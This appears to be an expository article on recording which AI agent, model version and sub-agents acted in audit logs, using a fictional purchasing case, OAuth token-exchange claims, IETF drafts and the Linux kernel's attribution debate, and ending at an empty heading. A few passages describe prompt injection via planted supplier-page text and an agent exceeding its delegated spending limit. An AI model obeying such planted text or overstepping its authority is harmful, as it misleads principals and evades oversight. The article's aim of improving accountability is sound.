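# Recording which AI model acted, separately from the person or organisation it acted for

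## What an action record can say about an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out, for instance by placing orders, editing databases or submitting code. The services that receive these actions keep logs, which often contain only the name of the person or company whose account the agent used. It is not settled whether the logs should also identify the agent, the model that drove it and the earlier models that model was derived from. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public part of this question: "What metadata is essential for an AI agent's identity?"

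A log of an agent's actions does not identify the model unless someone deliberately adds its name, because the agent, rather than the model, calls the tools. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets technical standards for the internet, describes how this works. The agent sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any results so far. It uses the model's output to pick a tool and call it, then sends the result back to the model and repeats the process until the task is done. The draft forbids giving the model the agent's passwords or keys, because an attacker could trick it into disclosing them. A system that receives the agent's call, such as an ordering system, therefore checks the agent's credentials and never the model's.

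### The parties behind one order

Suppose that Alice, a purchasing manager at a manufacturer, has an agent that reorders parts. One morning it orders 900 units where the factory needed 90. Two days earlier, the software firm that runs the agent had moved it from version 1 to version 2 of its model, which we can call Alder. The agent did not work out the quantity itself, though. It asked a sub-agent, a second agent to which it hands part of the job, how many units to buy. The sub-agent runs Birch, a model from a different developer, and it returned 900. (The case is fictional, and so are both models.)

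Alice is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose authority it uses. She in turn acts for the manufacturer, whose money she spends. Security engineers use "principal" more loosely, for any party with an identity in the system, including the agent. The software firm is the operator because it runs the agent. If the manufacturer had built and run its own agent, operator and principal would be the same company. Alder's developer trained the model and may not know about Alice.

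The other two items on the list are software. An agent instance is one run or session of the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats it as roughly one chat session with one user, and compares its identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single Boeing 747 and can be used to find its maintenance and incident history. A model version is a specific set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. It is more specific than a product name because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a product such as ChatGPT can run on different models. A record that names only ChatGPT therefore doesn't identify which model acted.

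Two instances of the same model version can behave differently because they received different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. An instance identifier lets the operator find and stop the run that went wrong. If the fault may lie in the model's weights, a version identifier lets the operator find every other run that uses them.

### Logs, credentials and borrowed names

NIST's glossary entry *audit log* most often defines the term as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations took place. A NIST rule, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires each entry to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any "individuals, subjects, or objects/entities associated with the event". Alice is clearly an individual associated with the order. Her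 agent, Alder and Birch are arguably entities associated with it. The wording does not settle which of these, beyond Alice, an entry must identify.

A service can reliably record only the identities that a credential reveals. A credential is whatever the service checks before it allows an action, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or an access token, which is a digital pass that states what its holder may do. If Alice gives the agent her password, the ordering system cannot tell that Alice is not at the keyboard. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, describes this as common among both individuals and employees. It also describes a variant in which people install an agent on their own computer and let it run under their own user account.

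Engineers call this impersonation, even when Alice agreed to everything. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the term in *RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, and most later work follows their definition. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from B there. The rights may be narrow and may expire after one use, but it is still impersonation if the receiving service sees only B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and acts as B's representative, with a credential that can carry both names. The standard leaves the choice between the two to local policy. An ordering system that uses impersonation could therefore work as designed and still produce a log in which Alice's agent does not appear.

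### Four versions of the log line

Here is the same order as the manufacturer's purchasing system might record it, with a little more each time.

```
ALICE ONLY
09:12  order placed, part 7731, quantity 900
       user: alice

ALICE AND THE AGENT
09:12  order placed, part 7731, quantity 900
       user: alice
       agent: purchasing, run 4417

ALICE, THE AGENT AND THE MODEL VERSION
09:12  order placed, part 7731, quantity 900
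       user: alice
       agent: purchasing, run 4417
       model: Alder, version 2

ALL OF THESE PLUS THE SUB-AGENT AND ITS MODEL
09:12  order placed, part 7731, quantity 900
       user: alice
       agent: purchasing, run 4417
       model: Alder, version 2
       quantity supplied by: stock agent, run 0932
       model: Birch, version 5
```

If the log records only Alice's name, an investigator can tell that somebody or something using her account ordered 900 units at 09:12, but not whether she typed the number herself. This matters because a faulty agent may place the same order again tomorrow, whereas a typing slip is a single event. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in, reports that an agent's call is often "logged indistinguishably from an action taken directly by the user". Such a log also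 gives Alice no evidence to support her if she says that she never saw the figure.

Naming the agent in the line removes that doubt. The investigator can ask the operator for the history of run 4417, and the operator can stop that run without stopping the others. The run number matters because agent platforms typically register once and then run many instances under that registration, as McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a draft extension to the OAuth standard by which users let one program act for them at another. A log that contained only the word "purchasing" would lump together every session the operator runs. The minimum audit record that Kasselman and colleagues require is close to the line with Alice and the agent. It includes the agent's identifier, the user who delegated authority, the tool, the action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time,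 but not the model.

Adding "Alder, version 2" to the record lets someone separate the agent's orders before the upgrade from those after it, and ask the operator whether other customers on version 2 have had similar trouble. McGuinness's draft includes a worked example with a sample audit sentence that gives the user, the agent instance and the model with its version number. If the version isn't recorded, an investigator could still work it out by matching the time of the order against the operator's upgrade history, if the operator kept one and is willing to hand it over.

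The version can also mislead. A tenfold error two days after an upgrade seems to be caused by the upgrade, and a record that lists only Alice, the agent and Alder version 2 gives the reader no reason to look elsewhere. Only the longest record shows that the number came from a different agent running a different company's model.

Even then, the log doesn't show that Birch was at fault. The stock agent may have read a spreadsheet in which a person had typed an extra zero, or it may have correctly answered a badly worded request. Alder version 2 also accepted the 900, where version 1 might have flagged a quantity ten times the usual one. To find out, someone would have to run version 1 on the same inputs, and the log can at most show which inputs and versions to use.

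The entry for the stock agent is also the hardest to obtain, because most designs for agent records track authority, and the 900 was passed on as data. In McGuinness's scheme, a sub-agent joins the delegation chain, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed from the principal, when it needs its own access token. A stock agent that only returns a figure to the agent that asked for it needs no token for the ordering system, so it would not appear in the chain. Booth and colleagues list linking users to agents, logging agents' actions and tracking data inputs as separate areas of work, and the wrong quantity falls under tracking data inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for calls between agents, with fields for the calling agent, the agent called, the task, the permissions and the outcome, which is "completed", "failed" or "rejected". The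 stock agent's forecast would be recorded as "completed", with no field for the agent's model or the answer it gave.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a record with separate fields for the agent's version, the model and the delegation chain. The record also lists the identifiers of the retrieved passages that entered the agent's context, as opposed to everything the agent could have looked up. Separating the agent's version from the model is useful because an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions without changing the model, or swap the model and leave everything else the same.

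The manufacturer may be unable to assemble all this alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has developers build the logging into their agents and has the organisations that deploy those agents configure and protect it. Where several agents take part, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that shares out tasks among them) keeps the trail coherent across company boundaries. In Alice's case the operator would do this, since her own company's purchasing system recorded only one agent placing one order.

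None of the four lines contains lineage, the record of which models and training steps a model was derived from. Developers can train an existing model further, so Birch version 5 might be another firm's model with some extra training on warehouse data. Similarly, "Alder version 2" does not by itself show whether its developer built it from version 1 or trained it from scratch. Lineage belongs in a different kind of record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) draws this contrast when it discusses a system by Ojewale and colleagues. The system's tamper-evident entries cover a model's life from its first training through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) to deployment and monitoring, but they leave out what an agent does at run time, such as its tool calls, delegation to sub-agents and retries. To trace the order back to Birch's ancestry, an investigator would need both records,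 and a precise model version in the log to link them.

### What happened, who must answer, who pays

When one agent deletes a file at another's request, a good log can establish which agent asked and which one deleted the file, but not who is accountable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* comes close to treating a better log as enough to settle accountability, because it asks who is accountable in this case and replies with a list of things to log.

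Alice's order raises three questions, which can have different answers. Attribution concerns which agent, model or person contributed to the outcome. Here, the stock agent running Birch supplied the quantity, and the purchasing agent running Alder version 2 placed the order. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the outcome by explaining it and putting it right. The manufacturer may have a standing rule that the purchasing manager answers for every order, whatever software prepared it. Alice must then answer for this one even if everyone agrees that the number came from Birch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends arrangements of this type, in which accountability is assigned in advance to roles such as system owners or approval authorities and does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. It also calls for identifiers fine enough to tell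 otherwise identical agents apart, so it evidently treats attribution as useful even where responsibility is already fixed.

Liability is about who bears the cost. The supplier might hold the manufacturer to all 900 units, and the manufacturer might then try to recover the money from the operator under their service contract. Whether anyone could recover money from the developer of Birch would depend on contracts and law that no log contains. Attribution can still affect the result. Chan and colleagues give the case of an outsider who hijacks an instance. If investigators can tell that instance from the others, a court has some basis for shifting the loss away from the user. But a record that a model supplied the number never determines which company pays without a rule from outside the record.

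There are four views on how much the record should contain. The first is that it need only identify the person or organisation accountable for the action, whatever software they used. The second is that it should also identify the agent, so that readers can distinguish what a person did from what their agent did with their authority. The third is that it must also identify the model, including its exact version and the models it was derived from, because a fault in any of these may affect many agents at once. The fourth is that AI agents must be identified as actors in their own right, with an identity that does more than point to the person or organisation behind them.

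## The view that only the accountable person needs naming

When Alice's agent orders 900 units instead of 90, somebody has to explain the mistake, settle it with the supplier and perhaps pay for it. The models, Alder and Birch, can't do any of this, and they can't be fined or dismissed. On the first view, the record should therefore identify Alice or her employer, and the software she used is no more relevant than her choice of spreadsheet. Recording "Alder, version 2" next to her name might even do harm, because it gives Alice something to blame and she may then check the next order less carefully.

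Two American legal scholars made the legal version of this argument in 2015. Jack Balkin noted that the law does not treat AI systems as having rights or responsibilities, so it must decide "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when such systems bring benefits or cause injuries. Ryan Calo, whom Balkin cites with approval, wrote that little is gained by "pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent". Calo's remark concerned the robots of 2015 and may need revising for agents that can plan a day's work. Balkin's point is less dated because it depends on who can hold legal duties, not on how capable the software is.

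Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, quote both scholars before arguing that law will eventually need more than the accountable person's name. They call a link between each action of an AI and a human principal "thin" identity. They compare it to the banking rules that tie transactions to identifiable customers so that investigators can detect fraud and money laundering.

### The Linux kernel's policy

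The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about such records in public and in unusual detail. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. An accepted patch enters the project's permanent history as a commit. The commit message ends with tags, short lines that mostly name the people involved. A contributor takes responsibility for a patch by adding a "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

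Some developers doubt that anyone can certify this for code a model wrote. Red Hat, which sells Linux-based software, answers that contributors have always signed off on routine code that was nobody's creative work. In its view, the certificate's real purpose is to have someone take responsibility.

The kernel's debate about AI intensified in 2025, after the developer Sasha Levin gave a conference talk about using a large language model (LLM) to generate a patch. LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, reported that this surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch. David Alan Gilbert then proposed a "Generated-by" tag to identify the tool. Steven Rostedt suggested treating AI as another developer and crediting it whenever a human would get credit for the same help. Kees Cook (2025) replied that the kernel already had tags for that, and filled them in for an LLM with a joke email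 address that began "not@" and ended "legal.standing".

The maintainers reached a consensus at their 2025 summit, and Levin wrote it up as a policy that December. Levin had promised to put something in writing but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy shipped with Linux 7.0, which Linus Torvalds (2026) released on 12 April.

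The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by tag, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the patch must review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off in their own name and take "full responsibility for the contribution". On their own, these rules fit the view that only the accountable person needs naming. But the policy also asks for an "Assisted-by" tag that gives the agent's name and model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. Ordinary tools such as compilers and text editors need no mention. The tag is meant to help track the changing role of AI in kernel development. In November 2025, a reviewer replying to an earlier draft asked whether "mentioning LLM version is strictly required".

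### The case against the model version

Jori Koolstra (2026) says the argument began after Koolstra read the policy and named the model in some clean-up commits. On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed in *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that the tag be cut to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner could not see what the project gained from the detail and complained that the kernel's history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule at all or, as Brauner said the next day, to let each part of the kernel set its own.

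Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons for recording the model, both remembered from earlier discussions. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright grounds, or a model turned out to be prone to a particular type of security flaw, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever prove worthwhile.

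Krzysztof Kozlowski doubted the copyright reason, asking whether kernel developers would really go through the history and revert commits if a court ruled that a model's output derived from somebody else's code. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) replied that some information was better than none, but also expected copyright to be a non-issue. Kozlowski's question is a good one, but it applies less to Corbet's other reason, because developers can check a few hundred commits for a known type of mistake without reverting any of them.

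Many AI-assisted changes also went untagged. Corbet counted 706 commits with an Assisted-by tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. In August Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, wrote in a summary preserved in the kernel's commit log that a third to a half of the patches for the next networking release seemed to be low-priority, AI-driven fixes and clean-ups. That is one maintainer's impression of one part of the kernel in a later release, but it is far above 5%. A filter that Kicinski had set up may have contributed to the gap, since it removed the tags from networking commits to keep them free of advertising (Kicinski, 2026).

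Kicinski's more serious objection was that the tags are not missing at random. The patches that most need a label come from inexperienced developers who simply trust the model's output, and these developers tend to leave it off, either from shame or because they want full credit. Vlastimil Babka added that maintainers cannot prove that an untagged patch came from an LLM, so the rule penalises those who disclose. Laurent Pinchart (2026) thought that concealment has consequences too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will hold a contributor who deceives them to a higher standard.

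Tags like these are too unreliable for statistics about AI use, but they would still be of some use for the searches Corbet had in mind. If a model was found to repeat a particular mistake, developers could start by checking the commits tagged with its name, as long as they did not assume the untagged ones were safe.

Theodore Tso, quoted by Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), saw a practical difficulty with naming models, because some developers use unreleased ones whose names are not public. He added that the harness, the program around the model, is also relevant. Carvalho Chehab saw no more point in crediting an LLM than in crediting a compiler or a search engine. Kozlowski took the same view: "I trust (or not) the person, regardless what tool they use."

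On 2 July Jeff Layton went further than Brauner and posted a patch, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, that would have deleted the tag. Layton argued that contributors followed the rule unevenly, that the tag advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Pinchart pointed out that a separate kernel document would still have included a request that contributors disclose their use of code-generating tools.

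Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, asked Layton not to do it. Kroah-Hartman (2026) reviews a patch differently when an LLM helped to write it and wanted the tag as a signal for that. He wasn't interested in the model's name, so the tag could contain anything, even a made-up name. Stoakes valued the tag as an easy way to bring up the subject, since a maintainer who has to accuse a contributor of using an LLM risks an angry response.

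Several reviewers wanted to know how much the LLM had done. David Hildenbrand (2026) gave examples ranging from translating the commit message to writing everything for a submitter who has "no clue" what the patch does. "Claude:claude-3-opus" would look the same in both cases. Konstantin Ryabitsev later tried out a tag that lists the LLM's tasks, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

### What the kernel merged

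The Linux kernel adopted Brauner's shorter tag. Corbet, nervous about setting policy alone, reposted the patch on 22 July and asked for the consent of the Technical Advisory Board, which had produced the original document. Corbet also asked whether the change would be enough to stop a maintainer from stripping the tags. The patch entered the documentation branch on 3 August. Torvalds merged it on 20 August for Linux 7.3, with a note in which Corbet called it a "(hopefully) consensus change". By early November, the kernel source had reached the first test version of 7.4.

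The policy's own example shows the difference:

```
LINUX 7.0
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse

LINUX 7.3
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

The tag can still name a code analysis program, such as Coccinelle or sparse, that helped to find a bug, but not the model that wrote the fix. The revised Linux kernel documentation keeps the same rules on human responsibility. Layton's patch, which would have recorded only the person, was not merged. The kernel records that a person is responsible and that an LLM helped, but not which LLM.

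### Other open-source projects

The contributor guidance for Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, discourages listing AI agents as authors or co-authors of commits. A contributor called sedited (2026) proposed this one-line addition on 24 July 2026, in *Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors*, and a maintainer merged it the next day. The reasoning was that a co-author should be someone who can fully understand the change.

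Another contributor, l0rinc, supported the proposal, arguing that AI agents are tools like compilers and proofreading software, and that nobody lists Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as a co-author. Listing tools "dissolves responsibility", which l0rinc thought the author should bear in full. The comment ends with a note that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had proofread it, that they were not co-authors, and that any bad grammar was l0rinc's own fault. Naming the models there left no doubt about who was responsible for the grammar. A record can have separate entries for authorship and disclosure. The Bitcoin Core change deals with authorship, so it is weak support for leaving models out of a record.

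Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked at how common such rules are. They searched for AI-related terms in the contribution guidelines and policy files of the 1,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers host code. They then read the matches by hand and identified 118 policies, of which 92 allow AI-assisted contributions and 26 discourage them. Sixty of the 118 (51%) require disclosure, and 88 (74%) require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews and understands the contribution and stays responsible for it.

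Those percentages are shares of the 118 policies. Of all 1,000 projects, 6% require disclosure and about 9% require a human in the loop, while most have no AI policy. The disclosure figure is slightly too high because it includes the software framework Electron, whose policy encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. Projects with AI policies insist on a responsible human more often than on disclosure. The policy of Keras, a machine-learning library, places ultimate responsibility for any code entirely on the human author. Four projects explicitly state that contributors need not disclose AI use. One is the database ClickHouse, whose policy describes AI as a normal developer's tool, similar to a keyboard.

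The projects that require disclosure differ in what contributors must report. The Ghostty project, which develops a terminal program, asks contributors to state which tool they used, such as Claude Code or Cursor, and how much it helped. This is close to what Hildenbrand wanted, and it does not include a model version. In *Bad example?*, a forum thread among contributors to the Linux distribution Fedora, one participant was content with a generic tag but still wanted a way to mark models that people run on their own computers.

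### Whether a named person makes the model's name unnecessary

The tool argument is a good reason to name a person in the record, but it doesn't justify leaving the tool out. Programmers don't hold compilers responsible for anything, yet they keep careful track of compiler versions. According to the Linux kernel's log, developers raised the minimum version of the LLVM compiler from 15.0.0 to 17.0.1 in May 2026 because defects in earlier versions were causing trouble.

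They sometimes do the same with models. On 4 August, the day after the shorter tag entered the documentation branch, Willy Tarreau's new instructions for AI bug-hunting went into the kernel. The commit messages name the models he had tested them on, including Opus-5 and a variant of Qwen3.6. In one test, the models read dozens of past fixes to identify which had addressed security vulnerabilities. Opus and Gemini correctly identified two that the Qwen model missed. Because the results differed by model, a reader would have learned little from a report that "an LLM" had passed or failed.

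A defender of the first view can reply that nobody writes their compiler version into every commit. Because a patch is text, reviewers can read all of it before it takes effect, and if it is correct, it does not matter what produced it. Carvalho Chehab similarly said that a reviewer needs only a proper patch that passes review. This argument is persuasive for the kernel, and the revised policy protects the arrangement by forbidding an AI assistant to send anything itself.

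The kernel can do without the model's name partly because a person checks the work first and the work stays available for anyone to inspect. Alice, however, never saw the order for 900 before it went out, and the log line records only the quantity, not how the agents arrived at it. When an agent acts unattended, both safeguards may be missing.

Several of the kernel developers' complaints also depend on the tag being public and voluntary. The manufacturer's purchasing log is private, so naming a model there doesn't advertise it, and if the agent's software writes the entry automatically, an embarrassed user can't leave it out. Other complaints also apply to the log. An operator may refuse to reveal the model it uses, and Layton's demand for a clear purpose is fair for any log field.

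Balkin's own question gives one reason to record the model, because the human beings among whom law might allocate duties include the people who built the model as well as those who used it. If Birch tends to add a zero, its developer may bear some of the responsibility, but an investigator could not identify the developer from a log that contains only Alice's name. The investigator could instead ask the operator, who could ask the stock agent's supplier. That would take less work than putting every name in every entry, but it depends on records that other companies may not keep or share.

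A log that omits the agent sometimes will not even lead to the right person. Arbel and colleagues observe that tying an AI's action to its human principal requires telling AIs apart, since otherwise the action may be attributed to another AI's principal. If Alice and two colleagues each had an agent that placed orders through a shared company account, the account name would not show whose agent had ordered the 900 units.

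## The view that the agent belongs in the record beside its principal

If Alice and her two colleagues each had their own account, the log would lead to the right person, but it would still attribute to Alice everything her agent did. People who hold the second view want the log to name both Alice, because the order used her authority, and the agent, because it placed the order. They agree with the first view that Alice or her employer must answer for the order. In the OpenID Foundation's paper, South wants agents to act under explicitly delegated authority instead of impersonating users. At NIST, Booth and colleagues want companies' access systems to distinguish agents from humans. They also ask how to tie an agent's action to a human authorisation firmly enough that nobody can later deny it.

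### What Alice's name can hide

An order in Alice's name can hide a mistake by the agent, as with the 900 units, or a hijacking of the agent. Suppose the agent compares prices on the web, and somebody has planted text on a supplier's page telling any AI that reads it to order 900 units. Security engineers call this prompt injection. If the log contains only Alice's name, the manufacturer will probably suspect Alice, or a thief with her password, and nobody will think to check what the agent had been reading.

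The log can also hide that an agent exceeded its authority. Suppose Alice may spend up to $50,000 on an order but has allowed the agent only $5,000. If the agent places a $20,000 order with her credentials, the purchasing system accepts it because it is within Alice's limit, and nothing in the log looks unusual. If the agent has its own identity and limit, the system can refuse the order, or an auditor can at least notice it later.

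Chan and colleagues add cases in which the agent uses several services. In one, a user's recommendation agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the key that the agent uses there, but the agent can move on to the next service, and the forums cannot tell that they are dealing with the same agent. If the agent presents one identifier everywhere, the company that runs it receives several complaints about a single instance and can shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) accepts that OAuth tokens can help to trace an incident, but notes that they also work for only one service at a time. Internet addresses may not reliably identify an agent instance either.

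In another case, an agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call record. Each identifier links to the identifier of the agent that created the sub-agent, so the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

Both cases are hypothetical. Chan and colleagues concede that in the second, the police could trace internet addresses instead, and identifiers might only save them time. A scammer could also choose a company that issues no identifiers, or run the agents at home, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without them. Identifiers are therefore more useful for investigating agents whose users aren't trying to avoid being traced, as is the case in most mistakes and many hijackings. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments,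 mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

An attacker can also implicate an innocent user by attaching that user's identifier to a spamming agent, and the user may not have the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore say investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive. They also point out that a name the agent writes into its own request is worthless as evidence, because any attacker can write the same name, so the name has to come from a credential that somebody has checked.

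### How one token carries two names

Jones and colleagues had already described such a credential in January 2020, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). They wrote the standard with ordinary web services in mind, before today's AI agents existed, but it fits Alice's case well.

Alice logs in to her company's authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens, and receives a token that identifies her. Run 4417 of the purchasing agent has a token of its own. When it is ready to order, it sends the server both tokens, Alice's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and states which system it wants to use. The server checks that both are valid. Alice's token can include an entry called "may_act", which names the party that may act for her, and the server can compare this with the agent's token. If everything matches and company policy calls for delegation, the server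 issues a new token. Leaving out its expiry time, the token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent/run-4417" }
}
```

Engineers call each entry a claim. The "sub" (subject) claim names Alice, whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) claim names the agent. The other claims state which server issued the token, which system may accept it and what the holder may do there. The purchasing system checks the server's signature and can then copy both names into its log without relying on the agent to identify itself.

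If the agent had sent only Alice's token, the server could not have issued a delegation token. The new token would have had "alice" as its subject and no "act" claim, and the purchasing system would have logged an order from Alice.

The standard suggests limiting what a delegated token permits and how long it lasts, since any delegation creates an opportunity for abuse. Expiry times matter because the exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old ones, so the agent's token may keep working after Alice cancels hers. South calls cancellation across a chain of agents largely unsolved and suggests also capping the number of operations a token allows. A token limited to one order would still have let the agent order 900 units, but it would have blocked a second order.

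A token with one subject also works only when the agent is acting for one person. Companies put agents into shared chat channels, where several people with different permissions give them instructions, and South reports that no popular protocol supports this. If Alice asks for the parts and a colleague then changes the quantity, the "sub" claim can name only one of them.

### When another agent places the order

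The standard can also represent a chain of agents. Suppose that the manufacturer adds a checkout agent, and that the purchasing agent now hands finished orders to it. The checkout agent receives a token from the purchasing agent and exchanges it, together with its own, for a new one. The claims about people and agents now look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checkout-agent/run-0058",
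    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent/run-4417" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent acting now, and the "act" nested inside it identifies one that acted earlier. Each additional agent would add a layer, with the first agent in the innermost.

The purchasing system can log all three names, but the IETF standard requires it to consider only the current actor and the token's main claims when deciding whether to allow the order. Earlier actors "are informational only". The standard gives no reason for this rule. A plausible reason is that the server that issued this token checked the checkout agent's credentials but only copied the purchasing agent's name from an older token. If another company's server had issued that older token, the manufacturer would be relying on a check it never saw.

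The rule makes the inner names weaker evidence than the outer one. If the manufacturer stops trusting run 4417, the rule also prevents its purchasing system from refusing an order just because that run appears further down the chain. The standard is also vague about how to build the list, and does not specify, for example, whether an agent that makes two exchanges in a row should appear twice.

The stock agent, which supplied the figure of 900, is still missing from this token. It might need its own token to read stock levels from the warehouse database. At 09:11, the warehouse's log would then list Alice, the purchasing agent and the stock agent. At 09:12, the purchasing system's log would list Alice and the agents that placed the order. None of the standard's claims would show that the two entries belong to the same job.

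### Two proposed repairs to the chain

The first of two drafts from 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), tries to make the identifiers unambiguous. McGuinness complains that companies use the "sub" claim for people, service accounts, AI agents and other programs, with no standard way to tell them apart. Many also infer the agent from the "client_id", which identifies the registered application, but this fails when one registration covers many agents. In the draft, "client_id" identifies the application, "sub" identifies the person or organisation that gave the authority, and the "sub" inside "act" identifies whoever is using that authority.

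Under this profile, each "act" must also include the naming system its identifier belongs to, since two companies might both have a run 4417. It should include a label for the type of actor, such as "ai_agent". If the label is missing, a service with different rules for people and agents must not guess the type, and should apply the stricter rules. McGuinness gives the example of another Alice, whose agent books a business trip. The request passes from her employer to a booking company and then to that company's internal booking tool. Each organisation issues a new token under its own control, but Alice remains the subject throughout.

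This helps a reader understand the chain, but it doesn't prove that the earlier agents took part. McGuinness warns that a new token can list an earlier actor that its issuer hasn't authenticated, and leaves stronger proof to other specifications.

The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same from one token exchange to the next. The chain of agents can be either "declared" or "verified". In a declared chain, the authorisation server attests to the order of the agents, and everyone else has to trust the server.

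In a verified chain, each agent also signs a statement about its own step with its own key. The token carries a commitment that builds on the previous ones using hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data they are computed from changes. If somebody later rewrote the purchasing agent's step, it would no longer match the commitment in the checkout agent's token. An auditor would not have to rely on the server to know that run 4417 took part. But the signed statements are useful only if someone keeps them, which the draft lists among its security considerations.

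An agent does not join the chain merely by receiving a token, so a stock agent that only answers a question would still not appear. The draft has an optional extension in which a recipient signs an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a request. This could record that the stock agent took the job, but not that it answered "900". The draft deliberately excludes the content of requests from its scope. It also treats each token as a single path, so if the purchasing agent consulted three agents at once, an auditor would have to piece the branches together from several tokens.

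Neither draft helps much if one of the steps doesn't use OAuth. When Kühlewind and Birkholz presented their plans for auditing agents to an IETF mailing list in May 2026, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which a step relies on a cookie, an API key or a custom session token. South describes a harder case, in which agents click through websites in a browser as a person would. If Alice's agent orders through a supplier's web shop while she is logged in, the shop sees her session and has almost no way to tell the agent's clicks from hers. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would add a signature to an agent's web requests. The signature would identify the platform that runs the agent, but would not record what Alice allowed the agent to do.

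### Four types of audit record

Tokens control access, and a log of them leaves out much of what an investigator wants to know. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. A log entry for the booking doesn't help the user work out which of the three agents made the mistake, and so whom to ask for a refund.

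Their draft, dated 7 September 2026, proposes four types of record. The right-hand column applies them to Alice's order, with some invented details:

| Record | What it captures | Alice's order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | Alice asks the agent to keep part 7731 in stock. Later, the stock agent answers "900". |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The purchasing system receives an order for 900 units from run 4417, on behalf of Alice. |
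| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | Run 4417 lets the stock agent read the warehouse database until 09:30. |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, with the old state, the new state and the cause | At 08:50, Alice approves a higher spending limit for the agent. |

Every record contains a trace identifier shared by the whole job and a reference to an earlier event that led to it. An investigator could start from the order, follow its reference back to the preceding conversation, and find the stock agent's reply, which the delegation chain leaves out. The fourth type of record is useful because an agent's permissions may change during a job that lasts for weeks. With the full sequence, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 09:12, even if its permissions have since changed.

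The sample records identify the agent as "agent-42" and have no field for the model behind it, although South would add one called "agent_model" to the agent's identity token. The draft's sample token also illustrates McGuinness's complaint about "sub". The draft's text makes the user the subject of every token issued for the job, but the sample token has "agent-42" as its subject and mentions the user only in a separate list. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, so this may be a mistake, but a service that copied the example would record the agent as its own principal.

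### Why the recorder should be separate

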